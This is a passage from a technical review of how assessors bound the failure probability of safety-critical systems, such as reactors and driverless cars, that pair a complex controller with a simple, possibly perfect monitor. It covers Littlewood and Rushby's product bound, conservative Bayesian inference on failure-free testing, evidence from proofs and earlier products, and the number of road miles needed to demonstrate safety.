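Real assessors don't know *pA* and *pB*. They have beliefs about them, which Littlewood and Rushby represent as a joint distribution *F*, a weighting of every possible pair of values. The assessor's probability of system failure is then at most the average of the product under that weighting:

P(system fails) ≤ ∫ *pA* × *pB* d*F*(*pA*, *pB*)

If beliefs about *pA* and *pB* are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. If the beliefs are linked, it can be much larger. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers of both systems understood the job. If they did, *pA* is 1 in 10,000 and *pB* is 1 in 1,000. If they did not, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the product is 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high, because *pA* and *pB* are both high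 in the same case.

Few people can state a full joint distribution, so Littlewood and Rushby look for the causes of the link. They consider two: that some demands are harder than others, and that A and B share a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats both, such as a misunderstood requirement. They reject the first. A's failures come demand by demand, whereas a machine-checked proof of B covers hard and easy demands alike. That leaves common causes, and they put all the doubt about these into a single number, *C*. With probability *C*, the assessor assumes, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. Otherwise the beliefs are independent:

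P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB*

*PA* and *PB* are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities, leaving common causes aside. In the paper's example, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *PA* is 10⁻³ and *PB* is 10⁻². The product of *PA* and *PB* is also 10⁻⁵, and adding *C* gives the system a probability of failure on demand of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Half of that total comes from *C*, and better engineering of A or B cannot reduce that half. If the developers brought both *PA* and *PB* down to 10⁻⁴, the product would shrink a thousandfold, but the total would only halve. Ladkin's *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets *PB* at 10⁻³ and gets a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from *C*.

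The value of *C* comes partly from convention. British assessors often refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be a fair estimate for common causes alone, but they use 10⁻⁵ so that *C* also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. They acknowledge that this is a problem for trains and aircraft, which need much lower figures. Either claims of such extreme safety deserve scepticism, or *C* is too crude because it combines real shared faults with an assessor's difficulty in separating two opinions.

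Their reason for ruling out difficulty is also open to question. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later observed that seeing A fail may suggest that the problem both programs solve is hard, and so weaken belief in B. This concerns the difficulty of the whole job, not of particular demands, and a hard job could presumably lead to two flawed programs even if no requirement was misunderstood. An assessor can allow for this by raising *C*, but has no rule for how much to raise it.

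### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

A second method does not need *C*. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) use only the assessor's confidence in one claim about A and one about B, with no information about how the two are linked. They multiply the claims and add the doubts. In an example from Littlewood and Rushby, an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 1 in 10,000. The claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁸.

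The proof uses the fact that the product of two numbers can exceed 10⁻⁸ only if at least one of them exceeds 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one does is at most the sum of the two separate chances, however closely the beliefs are linked. This sum is usually too pessimistic because it double-counts the cases in which both claims are wrong.

The result is a level of confidence, though, not a probability of failure, and the rule puts no limit on how bad the system may be in the other 15% of cases. Littlewood and Povyakalo give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻². The assessor can be 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10 million. Yet the same beliefs allow an overall probability of failure of about 5%, or 1 demand in 20, because in the worst case the two doubts coincide,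 and then A always fails and B is certainly imperfect.

Few assessors would believe anything so extreme. If the assessor can rule it out by also being certain that A's failure probability is at most 10⁻³ and B's pnp is at most 10⁻¹, the bound on the overall probability falls from 5% to about 10⁻⁵.

The paper gives an even smaller bound, 2 × 10⁻⁶, for an assessor who is instead sure that the average values of both quantities are below the claimed limits. This bound is wrong, because an assessor can meet all the conditions and still assign a probability of nine in a million to the case where A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. That case alone contributes more than 2 × 10⁻⁶. For the same beliefs, a revised theorem by Zhao and colleagues gives 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 150 times as high.

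### Learning from failures

All these bounds depend on the assumption that a flawed B fails whenever A does. This assumption is safe as a worst case in a single calculation, but it causes problems when an assessor treats it as a belief and tries to learn from test results.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, worked out that such an assessor would have to believe B's failure probability is either zero or at least as high as A's. This belief rules out a simple backup that has one obscure flaw but is still less likely to fail than the complex system it backs up. Popov calls this distribution of beliefs quite unusual and doubts that anyone could defend it.

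The assumption that a flawed B always fails when A does also has a strange consequence. If B handles a single failure of A, the assessor becomes certain that B is perfect and that the system will never fail, because a flawed B would have failed too.

In Popov's example, A's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000 and cannot exceed 1 in 100, while B has an even chance of being perfect. Popov then calculated what the assessor should conclude from four possible results of 5,000 tests.

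| Result of 5,000 tests | Belief about B | Belief about the system |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | More probably perfect than before | Better than before |
| A fails once, B succeeds | Certainly perfect | Certain never to fail |
| B fails once, A succeeds | Certainly imperfect | Only as reliable as A alone |
| Both fail on the same demand | Certainly imperfect | Only as reliable as A alone |

The last two results are harsh but sensible. The second is absurd, because it makes a method meant to be cautious far too optimistic. An assessor could avoid the second result by recording only whether the whole system failed, but then the first three results would look identical, and confidence in the system would rise even after B had failed and could no longer be considered perfect.

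Failure-free tests cause less trouble, since the worst-case assumptions still hold afterwards. But Popov proved that such tests can make an assessor's initially independent beliefs about A and B dependent, so the assessor may no longer be able to multiply averages.

The product bound still holds, since it applies to known probabilities and involves no learning. But the problem limits how the makers of a driverless car could use the theory. A monitor is meant to catch the controller's failures, so successful interventions are ordinary events. An assessor who fed fleet records into this model would declare the monitor perfect after the first successful intervention. A more reasonable assessor might assume that a flawed monitor still catches nine failures in ten. One successful catch would then raise the probability that the monitor is perfect from 50% to only about 53%. Popov thinks that other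 ways of combining perfection with caution may avoid the problem, but leaves them to future work.

Zhao and colleagues had already relaxed a different part of the theory. A long run without failures cannot distinguish a perfect component from one that fails extremely rarely, so they ask only that B be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some tiny number *ε*. If *pB* now stands for the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

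P(system fails) ≤ *ε* × (1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*

For a reactor that expects two demands a year for 50 years, an *ε* of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars would face a million demands in ten years, so it would need a much stricter *ε*, about 10⁻⁸, for the same 99% chance. Quasi-perfection does not solve the problem that Popov found, because Zhao and colleagues still assume that if B is not quasi-perfect, it fails whenever A does.

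### From the reactor to the car

In a car, the controller's dangerous failures have a rate per mile, and only the monitor can raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the product bound to this arrangement. An accident of the kind the monitor should prevent requires a dangerous failure by the controller and a flaw in the monitor:

missed-detection rate ≤ *M1* + *FA* × *PB1*

*FA* is the rate at which the controller fails dangerously. *PB1* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to missed detections. *M1* is the rate of missed detections caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a lidar that supplies both. *FA* and *PB1* exclude the failures that *M1* covers.

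*M1* replaces *C* but is narrower. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a very simple check taken directly from the safety case is so unlike the controller that an assessor can judge the two independently, except for any equipment they share. That seems optimistic, because a false assumption in the safety case could mislead the developers of both.

The figures in this example are invented. Two cars have the same controller, which would cause one accident per million miles on its own, and the same monitor, which has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) of 1 in 1,000. In the first car, the monitor has its own sensors, and the little equipment it shares with the controller causes one missed detection per 10 billion miles. In the second, the monitor and controller depend on the same lidar, whose faults cause one missed detection per 10 million miles.

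| Rate per mile | Separate sensors | Shared lidar | Shared lidar, monitor's pnp cut to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***M1*** | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| ***FA* × *PB1*** | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| **Total** | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Miles per missed detection** | about 900 million | 9.9 million | 10 million |

With separate sensors, the monitor's pnp accounts for most of the total, so better evidence of its perfection would improve the claim. With the shared lidar, however, *M1* makes up 99% of the total. Lowering the pnp by a factor of a thousand would then add about 1% to the distance between missed detections, whereas adding a second lidar could multiply that distance by as much as 90.

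The figure of 900 million miles is an average over two different possibilities, and no fleet would experience it. There is a 99.9% chance that the monitor is perfect, in which case only the shared equipment matters and the fleet has one such accident in 10 billion miles. There is a 0.1% chance that the monitor is flawed, in which case, at worst, it prevents nothing and the fleet has one such accident every million miles.

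False alarms have a formula of the same shape:

false-alarm rate ≤ *M2* + *FB2* × *PB2*

*M2* covers shared equipment again. *PB2* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and *FB2* is the rate at which it would raise false alarms if it were imperfect in this way. A monitor can have one kind of perfection without the other.

The total risk again weights each rate by its severity, where *c1* and *c2* are the costs of the worst outcome of a missed detection and of a false alarm:

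risk ≤ *c1* × (*M1* + *FA* × *PB1*) + *c2* × (*M2* + *FB2* × *PB2*)

Suppose a flawed monitor would brake needlessly once in 1,000 miles, *PB2* is 1 in 100 and *M2* is one in a million miles. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per mile, or one in about 90,000 miles. If a missed detection costs $10 million and a needless stop costs $1,000, each kind of failure adds about one cent per mile to the risk of the car with separate sensors. With the shared lidar, missed detections add about a dollar per mile. But if the worst result of a needless stop is a lorry running into the back of the car, at a cost of $1 million, false alarms add $11 per mile, more than missed detections add in either car.

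The false-alarm formula has no counterpart to *FA*, the small number that helps keep missed detections rare. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that a *PB1* of 1 in 1,000 is enough to be useful, but that *PB2* may have to be as low as 1 in a million where a false alarm is dangerous. If testing shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, a *PB2* of about 1 in 1,000 may be enough. On the A340, a fuel alarm would only have sent the pilots to their checklists, so a modest claim about *PB2* would have been enough.

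Ladkin, whose account is mostly sympathetic, adds that the system needs a "perfect oracle" for A's health, which always detects when A has failed dangerously. This condition is easier to meet in a reactor, because B can monitor the reactor's own temperature and pressure and shut it down without assessing A. In a car, the monitor has to determine whether the controller's actions will cause an accident, so the monitor itself has to be the oracle.

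Littlewood and Rushby would answer that this is a question of fidelity, not perfection, as it was on Flight 903. The theorem still holds, but its formula has no term for dangerous failures that the monitored condition misses, so the assessor has to add one. In the invented example, if the condition misses one dangerous failure in ten, those failures add 10⁻⁷ per mile, as much as the shared lidar does.

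In simulation, the braking monitor from Munich missed about a quarter of the avoidable collisions with crossing pedestrians. If every avoidable collision counts as a demand, the monitor is certainly imperfect. Its pnp is then 1, and its braking in the other three quarters does not improve the formula's result. Its makers could claim probable perfection only for something narrower, for example that the monitor always brakes when the lidar shows an object inside the stopping zone on two scans in a row. They would then have to measure separately how many dangerous situations meet that condition in time for the car to stop.

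## Evidence from proof, development process and earlier products

Suppose the makers of the Munich monitor make that narrower claim, and a regulator asks how likely it is to be true. The product bound requires a probability of imperfection (pnp), which ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 in Littlewood and Rushby's worked examples for reactors. To estimate this probability, an assessor starts with a prior opinion and revises it using evidence from proofs, the development process, and the record of this product and earlier ones.

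### What a proof covers

A formal proof shows by logical deduction that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. For the Munich monitor, engineers would write the claim as a formula, and a proof tool would check that the program always commands the brakes when it detects an object in the stopping zone on two successive scans. Testing cannot show this, because there are far more possible pairs of lidar scans than anyone could try.

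According to Littlewood and Rushby, a proof may cover only the algorithm, or a detailed model of the software, or the code that actually runs. It may show only that the program never crashes, or that it does everything its specification requires. It can also cover the sensors, the brakes and the surroundings if engineers describe them mathematically, but anything the proof leaves out remains a source of doubt.

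The specification used in a proof may be wrong. The Munich monitor assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 7.5 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs about 11.7 metres to stop from 30 km/h instead of 7.6, so even a program with a flawless proof would brake about four metres too late.

The mathematical model may also differ from the real machine. A proof about an algorithm may treat distances as exact and calculations as instantaneous, whereas a real computer rounds numbers and sometimes finishes calculations late. The proof tool may have a bug and accept a false proof. A proof by hand, like the one for the 32-line monitor in *Certified Control*, avoids that risk but may contain human error.

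Proofs often do not cover sensor data. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the data on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Littlewood and Rushby cite the case to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has diverse backups. Proving that the software implemented the algorithm correctly would not have helped, because the algorithm itself was flawed.

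An assessor could assign a probability to each doubt and add them up. In an invented example, the chance of a wrong specification is 1 in 200, the chance of a dangerous gap between model and car is 1 in 500, and the chance that the tool accepted a false proof is 1 in 10,000. The pnp is then at most about 1 in 140. A tool that could never be wrong would lower this bound only to 1 in 143, so the assessor's time would be better spent checking the specification.

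A single fault found by testing or analysis disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say the makers must then replace the whole component. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, treat the repaired program as a new product that needs a new prior probability. This matters for cars whose makers update the software often. Engineers may be able to rerun a proof on each new version with fairly little effort, but a record of failure-free driving applies only to the old version.

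### Development levels and process evidence

Aviation has long matched the effort spent on software to the harm a failure could do. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, set levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more reviews, tests and independent checks. The guidelines for whole systems, ARP4754A, let designers mix levels if the parts are independent. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, one part can be at level A and another as low as level C, so a simple level A monitor can watch a complex level C controller. The 2021 edition of ASTM International's standard F3269 applies a similar idea to aircraft functions too complex for the usual methods, relying on a well-assured monitor and fallback to keep them within safe limits.

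Reaching level A does not establish a specific pnp for a monitor, such as 1 in 1,000. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does tie its levels to failure probabilities, but Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for believing that a given set of precautions will keep a program's failure rate below a given threshold. Even a reliable count of the remaining faults would not establish the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others.

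They think process evidence is better suited to a claim that there are no faults at all, since reviews and proofs are meant to remove faults. In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby similarly argues that each further round of checking makes it more likely that a program is perfect.

It is hard to say how much more likely. Strigini and Povyakalo describe one method that starts with the number of faults developers usually make and the share their checks usually catch. For example, if programs like the monitor contain two dangerous faults on average before checking, and the checks catch 99% of them, an average of 0.02 faults remain. If faults occur independently, the pnp is then about 2%. To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, the checks would have to catch 99.95%.

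Nobody can establish a figure like 99.95% with much confidence, because that would require knowing every fault in the earlier programs, including those nobody found. Littlewood and Rushby add that engineers know little about how much most methods improve reliability even on average, and that a particular product can differ greatly from the average. Some kinds of automated code analysis are exceptions because they can eliminate certain classes of fault completely, but that doesn't show that a stopping distance is correct.

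### Failure-free tests of the monitor itself

Tests of the finished monitor are more direct evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, worked out how far a run of failure-free demands should raise an assessor's belief in perfection. A full calculation would need a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could supply. The model therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few stated beliefs and reports the worst conclusion that is consistent with them and the data. It asks for two beliefs:

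- *θ*, the prior probability that the product is perfect, and
- *x*, the prior probability that it fails on more than a fraction *y* of demands.

After *n* demands without a failure, the probability of perfection is at least

*θ* / (1 − *x* + *x*(1 − *y*)ⁿ)

In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that the product is perfect and thinks there is a 5% chance that it fails on more than 1 demand in 1,000. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the probability of perfection rises only to 94.7%, and any number of further failure-free demands would add almost nothing. The tests have ruled out frequent failures, but the other 5% of the prior belief covers failure probabilities between zero and 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, all of it lies so close to zero that no test could reveal the flaw.

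Zhao and colleagues consider this too pessimistic to be of much use. Hardly anyone who doubts that a program is perfect would put all that doubt on a single failure probability, so they studied assessors who spread it smoothly, using Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, for illustration. The table shows how much the result for the same 10,000 tests depends on such assumptions, with a 90% prior belief in perfection in every row.

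| What the assessor assumes if the product is imperfect | Probability of perfection after the tests |
|---|---|
| Only that there was a 5% chance of more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 94.7% |
| The same, with the doubt spread along a Beta curve of any shape | 94.8% |
| The same, but the curve has a single peak | 99.3% |
| It certainly fails on at least 1 demand in 1,000 | 99.9995% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the last row is unreasonable, because nobody can rule out small failure probabilities in advance. The third row is more plausible. It would cut the doubt from 10% to 0.7%, which is close to a useful figure for the product bound. But most of the improvement over the first row comes from assuming the shape of a curve that nobody has observed. Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator might refuse to assume a Beta distribution. They also insist that assessors settle such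 restrictions before seeing the test results, because assessors could otherwise choose a curve that gave the answer they wanted.

### What quasi-perfection repairs

The method stops making progress because it requires a failure probability of exactly zero. Quasi-perfection requires only a probability below *ε*, so a flaw too rare to show up in very long testing no longer disqualifies the monitor.

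Zhao and colleagues compare the two ideas using a development process in which at least 90% of programs are perfect. At least 7.4% fail more often than once in about 730 demands, leaving at most 2.6% in between. They set *ε* at one in a million and calculate what an assessor could say about a program from this process that has passed its tests.

| Demands without a failure | Chance that the program is imperfect, at most | Chance that it is not quasi-perfect, at most |
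|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

The repair works only when the number of demands is well above 1/*ε*, and it helps the whole system less than it helps the monitor. If the controller fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, then after 10 million demands the bound on system failure is 1 in a million with quasi-perfection and 2.8 in a million without it. The bound with quasi-perfection cannot fall further because a quasi-perfect monitor may still fail with probability *ε*.

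For a reactor, whose *ε* could be 10⁻⁴, about 100,000 failure-free demands would bring a similar benefit. That is not far beyond the amount of testing Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars needs an *ε* of about 10⁻⁸. By the same formula, a million failure-free demands, or ten years of operation, would leave a chance of about 2.8% that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, which is no better than for strict perfection. To get a similar benefit, the fleet would need about a billion failure-free demands, which would take 10,000 years. Simulation could supply them sooner, but the simulated demands would have to match real ones very closely to reveal failures that rare.

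The starting figure of 90% also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues tried other numbers, loosely based on an experiment in which only 6 of 27 versions of a program got through extensive testing without a failure. If an assessor assumes that 22% of programs are perfect, the bound on the chance of imperfection never falls below 76%, however long the program runs without failing. With quasi-perfection, the bound still falls to about 1 in 7,000 after 10 million demands.

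### The record of earlier products

A company might justify a high prior by pointing out that it has built several similar monitors with the same methods and that none has failed. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, made an early attempt to calculate how much support such a record provides. They call products similar if an assessor has no reason, before seeing them in use, to expect one to be more reliable than another. The products may still have different failure rates.

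In their example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. If the assessor had only vague beliefs beforehand, a new product has about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the evidence were instead that the new product itself had survived 10 million demands, its chance of surviving another 10 million would be about 94% to 96%. With both kinds of evidence, it would be 98% to 99%. Littlewood and Wright suspect that, in general, n failure-free predecessors give a chance of n/(n+1), so a 90% chance would take nine predecessors and a 99.9% chance would take 999.

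*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to perfection. It treats each earlier product as a draw from a population of programs, and the assessor wants to know what share of that population is perfect. This is difficult because a product with a clean record may be perfect or may have a flaw that has not shown yet.

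The assessor therefore needs beliefs about how often the process makes perfect products, and also about how often it makes flawed ones that pass every test. In one example, the assessor

- has a 5% doubt that the process makes perfect products at least 90% of the time,
- gives another 5% to a share between 90% and 99%,
- is 95% sure that at least 0.9% of products would be flawed but pass, and
- is certain that no more than 6% would be.

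Ten clean products reduce the 5% doubt to 3.5%, and 50 reduce it to 0.8%.

These results are sensitive to the last belief, the ceiling on flawed products that pass. If the assessor raises it from 6% to 9.99%, ten clean products increase the doubt slightly, to 5.2%. This happens because the worst case now includes a mediocre process that makes 90% perfect products and almost 10% whose flaws never show in the tests, so about 99.99% of its products pass. A better process might make 99% perfect products, but if most of its flawed ones pass the tests and the rest fail, only 99.9% of its products pass, so a clean record counts as evidence for the mediocre process.

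Zhao and colleagues suggest that a plant operator and a regulator could negotiate over these beliefs one at a time, instead of arguing about the final figure. In one example, both consider the same 50 clean products. The operator starts with a 5% doubt and a ceiling of 0.91%, and ends with a doubt of about 0.05%. The regulator starts with a 10% doubt and a ceiling of 9.8%, and ends with a doubt of 11%. Negotiating this way would show where the two sides disagree, but they could not settle the disagreement using the products' record, because flaws that pass every test do not appear in it.

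Even the successful result supports only a modest claim, that the pnp is no higher than 1 in 10. Suppose an assessor could somehow see that all 50 products were perfect. With a pnp of 1 in 10, that would happen only about once in 200 tries, so the record would be strong evidence against a pnp that high. But it would happen 61% of the time with a pnp of 1 in 100 and 95% of the time with a pnp of 1 in 1,000, so 50 products are hardly enough to distinguish between these two. At the usual 95% confidence, it would take about 300 perfect products to support a pnp of 1 in 100 and about 3,000 to support 1 in 1,000, but no company builds that many monitors.

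The products also have to be similar enough to count. Zhao and colleagues find the argument fairly convincing for a product line from one company, with the same team, tools, checks and deadlines. It is weaker if the sample is all software built to a certain standard, because the companies may differ in skill and in how honestly they report failures. A record could also look too good if people remember successful products more readily than others.

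A car company with too few earlier products might be able to use cities instead. Zhao and colleagues note that the same model can treat one product in many environments as if it were many products, so a monitor that had worked in 40 cities might provide 40 clean records. The model would then give the chance that the monitor is imperfect in a randomly chosen city. That could help the company decide whether to expand to a 41st city, but it cannot be used in the product bound, which requires the chance that the monitor is imperfect in the same city where the controller's failure rate applies.

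### Monitors that are neural networks

All of this depends on the monitor being simple enough to be perfect. Many proposed monitors are neural networks, such as those that try to recognise camera images unlike anything in the training data. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that any learned model for a real-world application could be perfect, or even possibly perfect, because failures are too easy to find. Xingyu Zhao, a co-author, is also the first author of the three papers on perfection and quasi-perfection.

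They also describe obstacles to gathering the evidence. As with learned controllers, proofs are difficult because the networks are large and lack a specification. Some error may also be unavoidable. If two people label the same image differently, no network can agree with both.

The last point matters less for a monitor than it might seem, because perfection concerns only dangerous failures. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, the car may still brake in time. The argument that failures are easy to find is based on existing models and need not hold for a tiny network with a few inputs and a required output that engineers can write as a formula. They could try to verify such a network like any other program. The argument is convincing for a network that processes camera images of a city street, and one known dangerous failure is enough to make its pnp equal to 1.

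Bensalem and colleagues propose statistical guarantees instead, such as a limit on how often a network makes errors on inputs from real operation. For a monitor, this would be a probability of failure on demand. Its makers could no longer use the product bound and would have to find out how often the monitor and the controller fail on the same demands. If both networks learned from similar images, they could often fail together.

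Engineers can still use machine learning if a simple program makes the final decision. Jackson and colleagues' certificate scheme works this way, so the claim of perfection applies only to the 32 lines of ordinary code that check the certificate.

This works because a short program can check the evidence for a clear lane. A network that classifies scenes as familiar or unfamiliar provides no such evidence. If its output is "normal", a simple check cannot detect whether it has missed a fallen power line. Engineers could instead run the network alongside a simple monitor and let either one stop the car. The network could then catch some dangers that the simple monitor misses, and its own missed detections would not weaken the claim that the simple monitor is probably perfect. But the network would also sometimes stop the car needlessly, and since nobody could claim that it never does, its makers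 would have to measure how often.

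## What failure-free operation can and cannot show

Makers who cannot claim that a monitor is perfect have to show that it rarely fails. They can run it and count the failures, but a good monitor may not fail at all during the test. Zero failures in ten demands is much weaker evidence than zero in ten thousand, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

### The rule of three

If a monitor misses each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it handles *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A monitor that misses 1 demand in 100 has a 90% chance of handling ten in a row but only a 5% chance of handling 300. A record of 300 demands without a miss is therefore good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100.

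To find the number of demands for any other *p*, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

After 3/*p* demands without a miss, engineers can claim 95% confidence that the probability of a miss is below *p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For 99% confidence, engineers need 4.6/*p* demands without a miss.

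"95% confidence" means that a monitor with a miss rate at or above the limit would have missed at least one demand in at least 95% of such tests. The probability that a particular monitor is good enough is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior belief.

Good monitors can also fail this test. To show a miss probability below 1 in 1,000, a monitor has to handle about 3,000 demands in a row without a miss. A monitor that misses only 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

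### From demands to miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to whole cars in their RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

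Those miles would show only that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate itself to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes and injuries are more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare those rates with human drivers' rates, but only if the cars had no crashes or injuries.

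Two papers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft in 1993. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the common requirement that a critical airliner system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They reason that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

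Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system fails on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

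Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait much, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's test record and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way at that time to validate such extreme claims for systems that rely on complex software.

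Fleets can now be much larger than a hundred cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, calls the 400-year figure "just silly". In Jones's example, 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour on 250 days a year cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. The objection is fair for cars already on sale, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what makers could show before selling them. A fleet of 100,000 cars can provide that evidence only by exposing the public to whatever risk the cars carry.

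### Testing a monitor on the road

A monitor gets tested only when there is a demand. If the controller creates one demand per 100,000 miles, the 3,000 demands needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will take 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need almost 14 years to drive that far. If engineers then improve the controller so that it creates one demand per million miles, the car becomes safer, but supporting the same claim about its monitor will take 3 billion miles.

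The 300 million miles is close to the figure for a whole car because the two tests demonstrate similar failure rates. With one demand per 100,000 miles and one miss per 1,000 demands, the car has one missed demand per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate directly, by driving without a missed demand, also takes 300 million miles. More generally, if demands arise at a rate *d* per mile and the target is to miss at most a fraction *p* of them, testing the monitor takes 3/(*p* × *d*) miles, the same distance needed to demonstrate a combined rate of *p* × *d*. Splitting the claim between controller and monitor therefore saves no driving as long as all the demands come from the road.

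Engineers can save a lot of testing time if they can produce demands on a monitor faster than they arise on the road. Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimism about testing: a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. Showing that a system meets their reliability target takes over a million years of testing if it receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second. They warned that real tests would usually take longer, partly because somebody has to determine whether each answer was right.

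Reactor protection systems fit this exception well, and braking monitors partly fit it. If each simulated demand took ten seconds, one computer could run 3,000 of them in under nine hours, though they would still have to resemble real demands.

The rule of three needs a count of demands (*n*), and demands on the road are also harder to count than miles. When a monitor brakes, someone has to decide whether the danger was real. If half of 3,000 interventions were false alarms, the monitor handled only 1,500 demands, and the claim weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A missed demand may leave no record if the pedestrian jumps clear. During supervised testing, the human driver may also brake first, so nobody learns what the monitor would have done. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, suggests that the safety evidence include reliable counts of demands on monitors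 and of their responses.

### Adding prior evidence

The rule of three ignores everything about a car except its record. Strigini objected to this in the exchange with Jones, since nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it drives anywhere. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, take such confidence into account with conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao had already applied to claims of perfection. Here the assessor states two beliefs:

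- *θ*, the prior confidence that the car meets an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the limit *p* that the test should establish, and
- a floor, the lowest failure rate that any real car could have, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

In the example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The goal is a rate one hundred times lower, and the floor is one death per million billion miles.

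Many different distributions of belief are consistent with these two statements. Zhao and colleagues proved which one gives the least confidence after a clean record. It allows only two possibilities. With probability *θ*, the car only just meets the goal. Otherwise its failure rate is only just above the limit, because an unacceptable car of that kind is the most likely to get through the test. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

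*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The next table shows how many fatality-free miles the assessor needs to reach 95%. Zhao and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from their formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

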